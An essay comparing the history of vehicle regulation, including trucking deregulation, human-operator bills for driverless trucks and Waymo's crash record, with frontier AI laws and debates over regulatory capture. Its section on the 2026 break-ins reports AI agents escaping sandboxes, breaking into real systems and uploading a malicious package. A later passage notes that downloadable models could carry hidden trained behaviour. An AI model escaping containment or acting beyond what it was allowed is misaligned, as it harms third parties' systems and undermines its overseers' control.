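### Prices after deregulation

Controls on trucking lasted long enough for economists to study the effects of removing them. In the 1950s, American courts unintentionally created an early test by ruling that fresh and frozen poultry counted as unprocessed farm produce, which exempted it from the Act of 1935. The price of trucking both kinds fell by about a third, although the trucks, roads and drivers were much the same as before.

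Congress removed most controls on interstate trucking in 1980, despite strong opposition from the main truckers' association and the drivers' union, the Teamsters. The number of licensed carriers rose from about 18,000 to more than 40,000 within a decade. Certificates lost nearly all their value, and companies had to write them off. The Federal Trade Commission cites 1990 research by Winston and colleagues, who estimated that deregulating railways and interstate trucking brought consumers a net benefit of more than $16 billion a year in 1988 dollars. That total does not separate trucking from rail, where prices fell by about 22 per cent after inflation.

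Some states continued to regulate truck journeys within their borders into the 1990s. Prices for full truckloads were more than 32 per cent higher in states that regulated them strictly than in states that did not, but state rules on entry were not significantly linked to these prices. For that kind of freight, price control may have raised prices more than limits on the number of firms did. Part of the saving from lower prices came out of drivers' wages.

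Deregulation did not obviously make trucking less safe. Fatal crashes per mile driven by heavy trucks fell during the 1980s, but they fell for cars too, so the improvement can't be credited to deregulation. Safety rules on vehicles and drivers' hours stayed in force. Britain separated economic from safety regulation more explicitly. A 1968 Act replaced the 1933 licensing system with a licence for any haulier who kept his vehicles in good order and could afford to maintain them.

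Bus deregulation turned out differently in Britain, where Parliament ended route licensing for local services outside London in 1986. Costs and subsidies fell sharply, but fares rose by 17 per cent more than inflation between 1987 and 1994, partly because of the subsidy cuts. Companies rarely tried to undercut each other. Passengers usually took the first bus that came, so an operator gained more by running a few minutes ahead of a rival than by charging less. Streetcar companies had accused jitney drivers of running ahead of them in the same way in 1915. Operators had to give 42 days' notice of a new service, and a large company could use that time to fill the route with its own buses before the newcomer arrived.

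## Rules requiring a human in driverless vehicles

Regulators in the 1930s used certificates and route licences to control who could run a truck or bus, and they assumed that each vehicle would have a driver. Since 2023, American legislators have argued about whether driverless vehicles need a person aboard. Software now drives taxis in several cities and hauls some freight, and many bills would require a licensed person to sit in the vehicle and take over if the software makes a mistake. This person would be a paid safeguard against a machine the public does not yet trust, like the attendant who walked ahead of a traction engine after 1865.

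### The bills and their fate

California's rules already barred autonomous vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more from its roads, even for testing. In 2023, Heavy Duty Trucking reports, the legislature passed a bill backed by the Teamsters union that would have required a human driver aboard any such truck the state later allowed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Its sponsor, Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, introduced an identical bill in 2024. Land Line's *Rules on autonomous trucks a trending topic at statehouses* reports that she denied it banned the technology, since companies could test and deploy trucks with an operator, and accused the industry of wanting "a ban on humans in trucks". Newsom vetoed that bill too.

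Land Line's *Autonomous trucks spark state-by-state fight over safety and jobs* (2026) describes variations that other states tried. The magazine belongs to an association of owner-drivers, whose own jobs are at stake.

| State and year | Proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California, 2023 and 2024 | Human operator in every autonomous truck of 10,001 pounds or more | Governor vetoed both bills |
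| Colorado, 2025 | Licensed truck driver aboard, and in the driver's seat for hazardous loads | Governor vetoed it |
| Colorado, 2026 | Public vote on banning self-driving trucks over 26,000 pounds | Missed a deadline in the House |
| Minnesota, 2026 | Licensed operator in the driver's seat of any commercial vehicle, whatever its weight | Did not pass |
| Alabama, 2026 | Human driver for oversized or overweight loads that need a permit | Passed the Senate; before the House in April |

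Massachusetts had a similar dispute over taxis. In 2025 Boston councillors proposed an ordinance requiring a "human safety specialist" in every autonomous vehicle, and the Teamsters backed operator bills in the state legislature. None of these measures had passed by the end of that year.

New York law already effectively required a human operator, because drivers must keep at least one hand on the steering wheel. The rule predates driverless cars and affects them unintentionally, much as Britain's steam law affected the petrol car. According to the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2026), New York City let the taxi company Waymo test eight cars in parts of Manhattan and Brooklyn with an operator present, but opposition from the taxi trade made it unclear whether a service would follow. In January 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing driverless taxis outside the city, but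 she withdrew the plan the next month.

Unions have done better at stopping permissive bills than at passing rules that require a human operator. Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026) lists seven states where bills on autonomous vehicles had failed, including Missouri, whose bill would have allowed driverless trucks and cars and barred cities from regulating them. In 2024, however, South Dakota allowed trucks to run without a human operator, according to Land Line's *Autonomous truck rules under review in six statehouses* (2025).

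California ended its ban on heavy autonomous vehicles in April 2026. Under the new rules, a company must first test with a safety driver, then without one, and only then apply to run a commercial service (California Department of Motor Vehicles, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Each testing stage requires 500,000 miles for a heavy truck and 50,000 for a car. The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its hardware, software and operations are safe.

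This rule requires a human operator but provides a way to lift the requirement. Heavy trucks in the United States are involved in fewer than two fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would average less than a hundredth of a fatal crash in 500,000 miles, so a clean record over that distance cannot by itself show that a truck is as safe as they are. The test can reveal frequent faults, but the safety case has to cover those too rare to show up in it.

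### Jobs and safety

The Teamsters sued California over the new rules in August 2026. The union called the rules "an existential threat" to hundreds of thousands of union jobs and asked the court to stop the state from enforcing them (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules*). It estimates that about 400,000 people could eventually lose their jobs (Bonk, 2026, *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks*). The union has a stake in this estimate, but the threat to drivers' work is real, because saving the driver's wage is a large part of the reason to automate a truck.

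Union leaders often argue for jobs and safety together. In July 2026 Bill Davis, president of a Teamsters branch in Washington, D.C., said that a bill on driverless taxis there would hurt people who drive for a living and "anyone else who wants safer streets", Axios reports. In Yandle's terms, he was both bootlegger and Baptist. The safety argument may be sincere, since truck drivers share the road with driverless vehicles and know what can go wrong with a heavy load. But a rule requiring a human operator would protect drivers' jobs even if it prevented no accidents, so the union's support is weak evidence that the rule would make roads safer.

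Companies have also combined safety arguments with commercial ones. The truck industry argues that driverless vehicles would save lives and ease a shortage of drivers (Jenkins, 2026, *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*). Governor Jared Polis made a similar safety argument when he vetoed Colorado's bill, warning that it could slow innovation that might make roads safer. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the union's new course "obstructionist" in *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they’re suing to stop it* (2026) and points out that the union had long adapted to new technology.

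The companies say less about the cost of drivers. Driver pay and benefits make up roughly two-fifths of the cost of running a truck in the United States, and federal law limits a driver to 11 hours at the wheel before a long rest. A driverless truck averaging 55 miles an hour could cover 1,100 miles in 20 hours. If the truck had to carry a supervising operator and the limit applied to that person, it would have to stop after about 600 miles.

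In *Hands Off the Wheel*, Pearl (2020) argues from the history of the car that cost, convenience and consumer taste shape changes like the shift to driverless vehicles far more than law does. However, a rule requiring a human operator directly affects cost, so it could delay driverless trucks more than her general argument suggests. Pearl also notes that car makers and motorists lobbied Congress in 1907 for a federal licensing law to override the states, and that makers of autonomous vehicles have been asking for federal rules to override state ones too.

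The companies do not all want the same rules. Axios reports that Uber, which depends on human drivers and does not want Waymo to get too far ahead, is pushing for laws requiring networks to include both robotaxis and human drivers. A New Jersey bill would have required at least two kinds of sensor besides cameras, which would have excluded Tesla's camera-only taxis. Either rule might have some merit, but each would also help particular firms compete against a rival.

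Some disability groups, such as the National Federation of the Blind, also oppose operator rules, because blind people who must ride with a licensed driver can never travel alone in a car of their own. In October 2015 Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone through Austin in a Google prototype. Two months later California published draft rules that would have required a licensed driver in every such car, though it later dropped the requirement. Passengers with guide dogs also complain that human drivers refuse to take them, and the Justice Department sued Uber over such refusals in 2025. Other disabled passengers need a person's help, for example to secure a wheelchair. These arguments concern cars and taxis, and give little reason to take the operator out of a freight truck.

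### What the crash figures show

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, publishes the largest body of evidence on driverless cars. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo counts 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same places. It also counts 3 crashes that caused serious injury or death, 95 per cent fewer than the 58 expected at the human rate.

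The company counts its own crashes from reports that federal law requires it to file, and estimates the human rate from police records and traffic estimates for the same counties. It gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, since some districts are more dangerous than others, and raises the human rate to allow for a federal estimate that drivers never report 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction still about 74 per cent. A comparison of crashes that set off an airbag, which is not adjusted for unreported crashes, also gives a reduction of 82 per cent.

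The percentage by which Waymo's injury crash rate is below the human rate depends heavily on the human rate in each city. Waymo's rate was 90 per cent lower in San Francisco but only 65 per cent lower in Los Angeles. Its rates in the two cities were fairly close, at 0.67 and 0.86, but the human rate was 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, made its own comparison using federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024. Its researchers removed duplicates and cases where the automation was off, then judged which of the remaining crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that, over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers and 81 per cent fewer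 injury crashes. In Austin, their overall crash rate was 4 per cent higher than the human rate, but the sample was small.

Waymo's vehicles also had 88 per cent fewer insurance claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injuries than drivers generally, according to Swiss Re, an insurer working with Waymo, as summarised in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared with people driving the newest cars, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent, so modern vehicles alone do not explain Waymo's advantage.

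These studies still rely on mileage that Waymo supplies voluntarily. Other companies do not publish theirs, so IIHS could count 50 police-reportable crashes involving the robotaxi company Cruise but could not calculate a crash rate. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that crash counts without mileage confuse how well a system drives with how much it drives. Companies can also withhold unfavorable information. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023 after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, and accused the company of withholding video of the accident.

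The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out two more limits of the evidence: driverless taxis often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to be hurt in a crash, and the IIHS study included no driving on freeways, where 22 per cent of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen. Waymo's human benchmark also excludes freeways. The figures are thus strong evidence about taxis on city streets but very weak evidence about 40-ton trucks on interstates, the subject of most of the bills.

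People are bad at supervising a machine that rarely fails, which weakens another argument for requiring an operator. Supporters could say that the studies compare software with a human driver, while the bills would combine software with a human supervisor, which might be safer than either. But IIHS warns that monotony makes it hard for drivers to stay attentive in cars with partial automation. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, and federal investigators found that the safety operator in the driver's seat had been watching her phone. A supervisor can still help when there is time to react, such as when a car approaches a closed road.

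### The freeway bar of November 2026

Waymo's cars have repeatedly failed to recognise closed roads. On 18 May 2026 some drove into active construction zones on California freeways. The company paused freeway rides across the country and in June recalled nearly 4,000 cars over the fault. It resumed the rides in late July after updating its software, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). On 5 November three of its cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco.

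California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state on 11 November. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard" to public safety because they had repeatedly entered areas where people were working, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. It also suspended freeway rides elsewhere. The company had been using freeways in five of its 13 areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

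The bar is consistent with the crash figures, because a fleet can have few crashes on city streets and still have a dangerous fault on freeways. When one human driver misreads a row of cones, others may not, but every car in a fleet can make the same mistake, as three did at Burlingame. A repair can also reach the whole fleet, whereas nobody can correct thousands of human drivers at once. Waymo recalled about 3,500 cars after one drove into floodwater in Texas in April, according to ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026). But the November incidents followed a recall meant to fix the same fault, so California had good reason not to accept another promised update without evidence.

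### The four questions applied to both rules

Unions that stood to keep jobs were the main backers of the general operator bills, while the California regulator that had licensed Waymo imposed the freeway bar, citing recorded incidents. Reports of the decision name no union or rival company that asked for the bar. In April the same department had opened the state to driverless trucks against the Teamsters' wishes, so it is unlikely to have been acting for them.

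The bar also had stronger evidence of harm behind it. Nobody had been hurt in the November incidents, so the bar was a precaution, but the department knew which fault it was guarding against, where it occurred and that one repair had failed. Supporters of operator bills could point to individual accidents and to the obvious danger of a heavy truck. They had no comparable record of driverless trucks crashing more than other trucks, and the companies had no large record of them crashing less. For taxis on city streets, the best figures are evidence against requiring a human, unless a supervisor would prevent more crashes than the software already does.

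Minnesota's bill and California's freeway restriction on Waymo differ most in their terms. Minnesota's applied to every commercial vehicle, whatever its weight, route or performance. California's covers one company on one kind of road, and it lasts until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. It is also a sort of operator rule, since EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reports that Waymo will continue testing with trained specialists. A human remains the safeguard where the software has failed, and the company has a reason to fix it, whereas under a permanent rule it would still have to pay the operator after fixing the fault. Alabama's bill was closer to California's restriction than to Minnesota's bill, since Alabama's transport department had asked for a driver only on exceptionally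 large loads.

The ban is still broader than the fault because it covers miles of freeway with no roadworks, although a closure can appear anywhere and traffic moves fast around it. The ban also makes some trips longer and moves them onto streets with more pedestrians, which may make them somewhat less safe.

Nobody can yet tell how these measures affect safety, because vetoes stopped the most important operator bills and the freeway ban is less than a month old. Their likely commercial effects are easier to predict. A permanent operator rule would preserve drivers' jobs and remove much of the saving from automation, which would hurt Waymo more than companies that still rely on human drivers, such as Uber. The freeway ban gives competitors an advantage only until Waymo satisfies the regulator, and Waymo still provides more than half a million rides a week on other roads.

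## The car comparison in the debate over frontier AI rules

Existing crash statistics can cover driverless cars, so regulators can compare them with human drivers. There is no such record for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the companies that build them. Both sides of the debate over how to regulate it often turn to the history of the car instead. Opponents of new laws cite the red flag laws. In December 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and a state senator introduced a bill to slow the development of AI and presented it as "speed limits", according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026). The label is loose, because motor laws limited how fast a car could travel among other people, not how quickly manufacturers could bring out better cars.

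### Lindsey and the vetoed bill

*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (Lindsey 2026), a law review article about California's Senate Bill 1047, contains the most detailed comparison with the red flag law. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Their developers would have had to assess the risk of catastrophe and be able to shut a model down completely. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments and then said that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

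Lindsey accepts that Parliament was responding to real dangers in 1865, but argues that its rules grew absurd as vehicles improved and thinks SB 1047 risked the same fate. He also writes that coach and railway companies lobbied for the Act, relying on a 2015 feature in The Independent about a surviving red flag. Kyprianou, a student writing on the Open University's law school blog, cites the same feature and claims that Parliament made the law to protect coaches and trains. Lindsey quotes the Commons debate of April 1865 at length, but the bill under debate came from supporters of farm engines, who offered to require a walking attendant in exchange for an end to night-time restrictions.

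He is more careful about the damage to British industry. In a footnote he says that he is not trying to prove that the Act made Britain lose its lead in cars, and that his argument depends only on people having believed it did. This makes the comparison much weaker, since a common belief about the 1890s is no evidence that a strict AI law would drive companies abroad.

Only the part of his comparison about definitions holds up. Parliament's phrase "any other than Animal Power" covered the petrol car, which nobody had foreseen, so the law became stricter as technology advanced. SB 1047 would have become less strict. Lindsey cites a projection that the cost of training a model with 10^26 operations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. At a steady rate of decline, the cost would have dropped below the law's $100 million threshold in about a year and a half, and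 the law would no longer have covered new models of that size. The state could have changed the computing threshold from 2027 but not the one in dollars. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model released soon after the veto, used about 3 per cent of the threshold number of operations, yet it beat frontier models from a few months earlier on one test of general ability.

An early draft would have avoided this problem by covering any model likely to perform as well as those above the threshold. Legislators removed that clause in 2024 after technology companies and their trade associations objected. If the clause would have served the public, its removal is corrosive capture, Carpenter's term for an industry weakening a protective law. The record of the red flag law contains no comparable evidence about the railways.

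Lindsey's other examples point towards stronger regulation. Congress passed a vague steamboat law in 1838 and a more specific one in 1852, but it did not set up a single inspection service with qualified staff until 1871. The service regularly checked boilers and hulls and licensed the officers. Lindsey recommends similar expertise for AI and mentions the nuclear industry's resident inspectors, who have offices inside the plants. The Assure Act, a California bill of December 2026, would place outside safety auditors in major AI companies (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). Someone who accepts all of Lindsey's history could therefore support one of the most intrusive forms of oversight proposed.

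### Howell on precaution, Dickinson on courts

Bronwyn Howell of the American Enterprise Institute wrote the 2024 post that called the flag a classic case of precaution. She developed the argument in AEI's *Regulating Complex and Uncertain AI Technologies* (2025). She argues that lawmakers who face a hard question unconsciously answer an easier one. In her account, Parliament treated engines like runaway horses, and today's regulators treat chatbots like older data-processing tools, whose risks engineers could measure.

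She says the flag laws failed in three ways, first by keeping people from travelling faster. This criticism is fair for petrol cars after 1885, but much less so for an engine on its way to plough a field.

Her second point is that the flag guarded against an unlikely event, since an engine has no mind of its own and rarely escapes its driver. But the attendant had to deal with the horses that engines frightened, which did have minds of their own. She also says regulators could not restrict horse traffic because its users already had rights on the road, but furious driving had been an offence since 1835.

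Howell's third claim is that the flag gave people a false sense of security, so more of them died once cars could go fast. She gives no figures, and Britain had no national count of road deaths until 1908. The United States is a better test because Vermont's short-lived law was the only one of its kind there. American deaths still rose sharply after 1900, and the growing number of cars is enough to explain the rise.

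The petrol car's eleven years under a law written for steam engines support her remaining point, a warning against copying rules from an older technology. They don't show that governments should wait, because Parliament could have exempted light vehicles in 1885 and kept the attendant requirement for heavy engines.

Dickinson draws the broader lesson that legislators cannot know enough about a new technology to write good rules for it and should leave it to general law. He argues that courts can already hear a defamation claim over a chatbot's false statement or a product liability claim over a self-driving car. One proposal he discusses would treat an AI system as careless if it did more harm than the average for all the people and machines doing the same task.

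Cardozo's ruling against Buick, which needed no new statute, gives Dickinson one very good example from the history of the car. The rest of that history is less favourable to him. American courts left most victims of uninsured drivers with nothing. Dickinson recognises that nobody may be able to trace the fault inside a complex AI system, and he replies that judges could impose strict liability or presume carelessness. British and most American judges did neither for ordinary car accidents. Germany passed a statute to make vehicle keepers pay without proof of fault.

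His argument from ignorance also applies to some kinds of rule more than others. Legislators need to know what is dangerous to set a fixed technical limit, but they can require incident reports in order to find out.

### Capture charges from both directions

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist advising the White House on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also said the company was mainly responsible for a wave of state bills that was hurting startups (Pietsch (2025), *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder whose post had provoked Sacks, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Dario Amodei, the chief executive, replied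 that his policy views matched those of Vice President JD Vance, and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, also defended the company (Nolan (2025), *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

Amodei's best reply was about the terms of the law Anthropic had endorsed, California's Senate Bill 53, the successor to SB 1047. SB 53's heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the law burdens Anthropic and its largest rivals and spares most startups. An incumbent in Stigler's theory would instead want a barrier that stops new firms from entering.

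The law could still help Anthropic. The company had already published a safety policy, so a duty to publish one cost it little and might cost a less prepared competitor more. As in Sunstein's example of the safety device, the motive would be commercial, but the rule might still be good. Most of the cost would fall on a few rivals that can afford lawyers, however, so the law is a poor way to shut anyone out.

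In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) finds that technology companies have rarely lobbied for laws to keep out competitors. He worries more that other interest groups would capture a central AI regulator. The history of the car gives that worry some support, because streetcar companies and railways, rather than motor manufacturers, were responsible for the clearest cases of capture.

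Thomas Metcalf takes the risk from the industry itself more seriously in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025), which Dickinson cites. Metcalf identifies three features that make AI regulation especially vulnerable to capture: the technology changes quickly, companies know more about it than officials do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. These features make capture more likely but don't determine its direction, since a company that knows more than its regulator can use that advantage to obtain a strict rule for others or a weak one for itself.

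Most specialists have worried about weak rules. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews early that year with policy experts, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. A majority feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none, and most did not think that American policy had yet been captured. The experts also named 14 different goals for AI regulation. This makes capture hard to diagnose, because judging whether a rule departs from the public interest requires knowing what the public interest is. Wei and colleagues add that some accusations of capture seem to serve the accuser. Sacks came from venture capital, so this caution applies to him as well as to Anthropic.

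Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, describe how companies can use safety research to head off binding rules. A developer points out that the science of testing models is young, says that detailed legislation would be premature, and offers voluntary tests in the meantime. Their first example is Anthropic's response to SB 1047, which called the "nascency" of the science a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had used the same word in 2023. Yew and Judge describe an effect and do not say that the tests are useless or the companies insincere, so their account falls well short of the proof of intent that Carpenter and Moss ask for.

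Critics have thus accused Anthropic of seeking both too much regulation and too little. The two charges are compatible, since a company may welcome a mild law and resist a strict one. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS that covers the period to June 2026, finds that the most demanding state bills failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Companies may have got the laws they wanted, or legislators may have sensibly started with practices they knew to be workable. If this was regulatory capture, it was probably the weak kind, because the public still gets information it would otherwise lack.

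Attempts to measure corporate influence have so far settled little. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched 100 articles from around four AI policy events for 27 patterns of such influence. The AI Accountability Lab reports 249 cases in its summary, and the claim that regulation stifles innovation was among the most common. Articles can show that a company made an argument, but not that a legislator changed a clause because of it.

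Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal consultations about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society organisations cited significantly more research and law. This counts against the claim that companies swamp officials with technical material, though the finding does not cover private meetings, where a company has less reason to cite sources.

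The R Street Institute casts AI safety campaigners as the Baptists in Yandle's theory. The bootlegger must be someone who profits from a particular clause, and the candidates vary by measure.

### The break-ins of 2026

Until recently, supporters of AI rules had to rely largely on laboratory tests and forecasts. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026) reports that in July, OpenAI agents escaped the sandbox meant to isolate them and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

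Anthropic's September assessment covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a set-up error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but found no attempt to hide what they had done. The Australian magazine Information Age reported that an OpenAI agent also breached a portal for Australian Medicare data in June, and that the government did not hear of it until September.

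These incidents harmed computer systems and exposed data. They are evidence that current agents can break into other people's systems without being asked, and that developers' controls can fail. They are much weaker evidence about the disasters that motivated the laws. California's SB 53 targets "catastrophic risk", which The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* (2025) summarises as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage.

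All three state laws on frontier AI also came before the summer's disclosures. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and the Illinois legislature had passed its bill by early June 2026. Legislators were therefore acting as a precaution against a harm they feared. British MPs in 1865 had firmer evidence of danger, since traction engines had already been involved in fatal accidents.

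### Who is covered and who escapes

| Measure | Main requirement | Who is covered | Who escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; the framework only above $500 million in revenue | Anyone below the computing threshold, whatever the model can do |
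| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | Large frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Smaller companies |
| Illinois, SB 315, from January 2027 | Annual independent audits, starting in 2028 | Large frontier developers | Smaller companies |
| Federal pre-release access, June 2026 | Give the government access up to 30 days before release | Companies that agree to take part | Companies that decline, on paper |
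| Export-control order, 12 June 2026 | Withdraw two models | Anthropic | Every other developer |
| Proposal by two House committee chairs, November 2026 | Keep Chinese open models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure | Federal contractors and infrastructure operators | Other private users; American models |

Besides disclosure and incident reports, SB 53's duties include risk assessments and protection for employees who report dangers (Center Forward, 2026). OpenAI and Meta lobbied against the bill, and OpenAI published an open letter to Newsom about it. OpenAI and Anthropic later said that they supported New York's law, although they wanted a federal one. A political fund backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against Alex Bores, the legislator who had sponsored the New York law. A company's public position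 is therefore an incomplete guide to what its leaders support and how its money is spent.

Revenue is a poor measure of danger, since a small company can build a harmful model. Newsom made a similar objection to SB 1047 when he vetoed it. Congress's 1935 trucking law also left a gap, for trucks that factories owned, but that law protected established hauliers. The exemption in the AI laws favours newcomers, so its drawback is less safety rather than less competition.

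The definition of an incident is a more serious fault. California's law counts a loss of control, or a theft of a model's weights, only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also counts harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. An agent that breaks into a company's servers without hurting anyone could fall outside all of these categories, yet this kind of failure happened in 2026. Britain's Motor Car Act of 1903 was better drafted on this point because its duty to stop applied even when the car had touched no one.

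Illinois adds outside audits, which answers Lindsey's objection that companies left to assess their own risks may comply only on paper. The value of the audits will depend on who chooses and pays the auditors, since checks can end up with an interested party, as when California let a motoring club issue driving licences to its own members.

The executive order of June 2026 described early federal access to models as voluntary and disclaimed any intention to license them. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

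No company is known to have asked for the order. Rivals gained 19 days without Anthropic's best models, but any restriction on one firm helps its competitors, so the gain is little evidence that they sought it. The government's motives are harder to judge. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* recounts that in March a federal judge had granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in its dispute with the Defense Department, which had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. That dispute makes retaliation a possible motive but does not show that the order was retaliatory.

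The lack of procedure is a stronger ground for criticism. LawAI argues that even if the decision was justified, officials seemed to have been caught by surprise, relied on powers never designed for frontier AI, and gave the company no due process. Two road orders followed better procedure. Sir George Grey had the police check complaints before he restricted engines to travelling at night, and California's freeway restriction specifies the fault that Waymo has to fix.

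Congress has a possible remedy. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would set federal duties for frontier developers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares these duties with state laws. The draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). A narrower successor, the FRONTIER Act, keeps the transparency rules, audits and incident reports, and adds an emergency power. It would override state law in only three specific functions, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. An emergency power written into law could still be abused, but a court could check its use against the law's terms.

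In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees recommended barring Chinese models with downloadable weights from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The Record reports that they named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the American companies using such models, which are cheap and easy to adapt. The chairs called this use a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years.

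American developers would gain customers from the ban, and OpenAI had asked for something similar. In a March 2025 letter that Dickinson cites, it urged the government to ban models from DeepSeek, which it described as "state-controlled". OpenAI is thus a plausible bootlegger for this proposal, though nothing links its letter to the chairs' report. The chairs also want to build up American open models, which would compete with OpenAI's paid ones.

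The security argument has some force. A downloaded model running on a company's own computers does not send data to its maker by itself, but the maker could have trained it to behave badly in certain situations, and nobody can yet test for that reliably. Country of origin is therefore a crude but understandable substitute for a test. Limiting the ban to federal work and sensitive infrastructure also targets the harm much more closely than a general ban would.

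### Where the comparison fails

Car deaths were frequent, and governments could count them. In the first year after Britain ended its general speed limit, road deaths fell by 614. Chance might move a total of about 7,000 by roughly a hundred, so the fall was clearly real, though its cause was open to dispute.

Rare disasters provide no such signal. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were 1 per cent a year and a law halved it, the chance of ten years without one would be about 95 per cent, compared with about 90 per cent without the law. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be almost no evidence of whether the law had worked, or whether the risk had ever been as high as 1 per cent. Supporters could credit the law, and opponents could cite the same record to call it needless.

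The nearest parallel in road history is the steam carriage of the 1830s. Its safety record depended on a single explosion near Paisley, which could kill only the people in or near one carriage. Ball points out that software can be copied without limit, so one harmful capability can spread quickly to a great many users. Legislators can usually wait to learn from a crash, but the first AI catastrophe may be too harmful for them to do the same.

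Markus Anderljung and colleagues make this case for acting early in their proposal *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They acknowledge that identifying the risks in advance is far from straightforward, and that strict rules could backfire if companies moved to countries with lighter ones.

Regulators can look for warning signs instead of waiting for catastrophes, and the break-ins of 2026 are warning signs of a sort. Counting them will not be enough, because SB 53 requires reports of incidents but no figures on how much work the agents did, just as the early British road tables gave deaths without mileage. A rising number of reports could mean worse models, wider use or more honest companies.

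AI models are also harder to test before release than cars are. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) argues that crash tests work because engineers understand the physics that connects them to real crashes, so a car that protects its passengers at one speed will also protect them at lower speeds. No comparable theory connects a model's score on a safety test with its behaviour after release. The agents in Anthropic's incidents behaved dangerously partly because their surroundings were not what the testers had intended, which a score from a closed test could not have predicted.

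Insurance faces the same shortage of data. Motor insurers in Massachusetts could set prices from thousands of claims a year, whereas an insurer of frontier AI would have no catastrophic claims to study. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that insurance still has real potential for frontier AI, because insurers are good at gathering information and have reason to demand precautions from their customers, but that the government would have to intervene to realise it. Lawsuits alone would be weaker still, since a large enough disaster would bankrupt the company responsible and leave its victims in the position of people hit by an uninsured driver.

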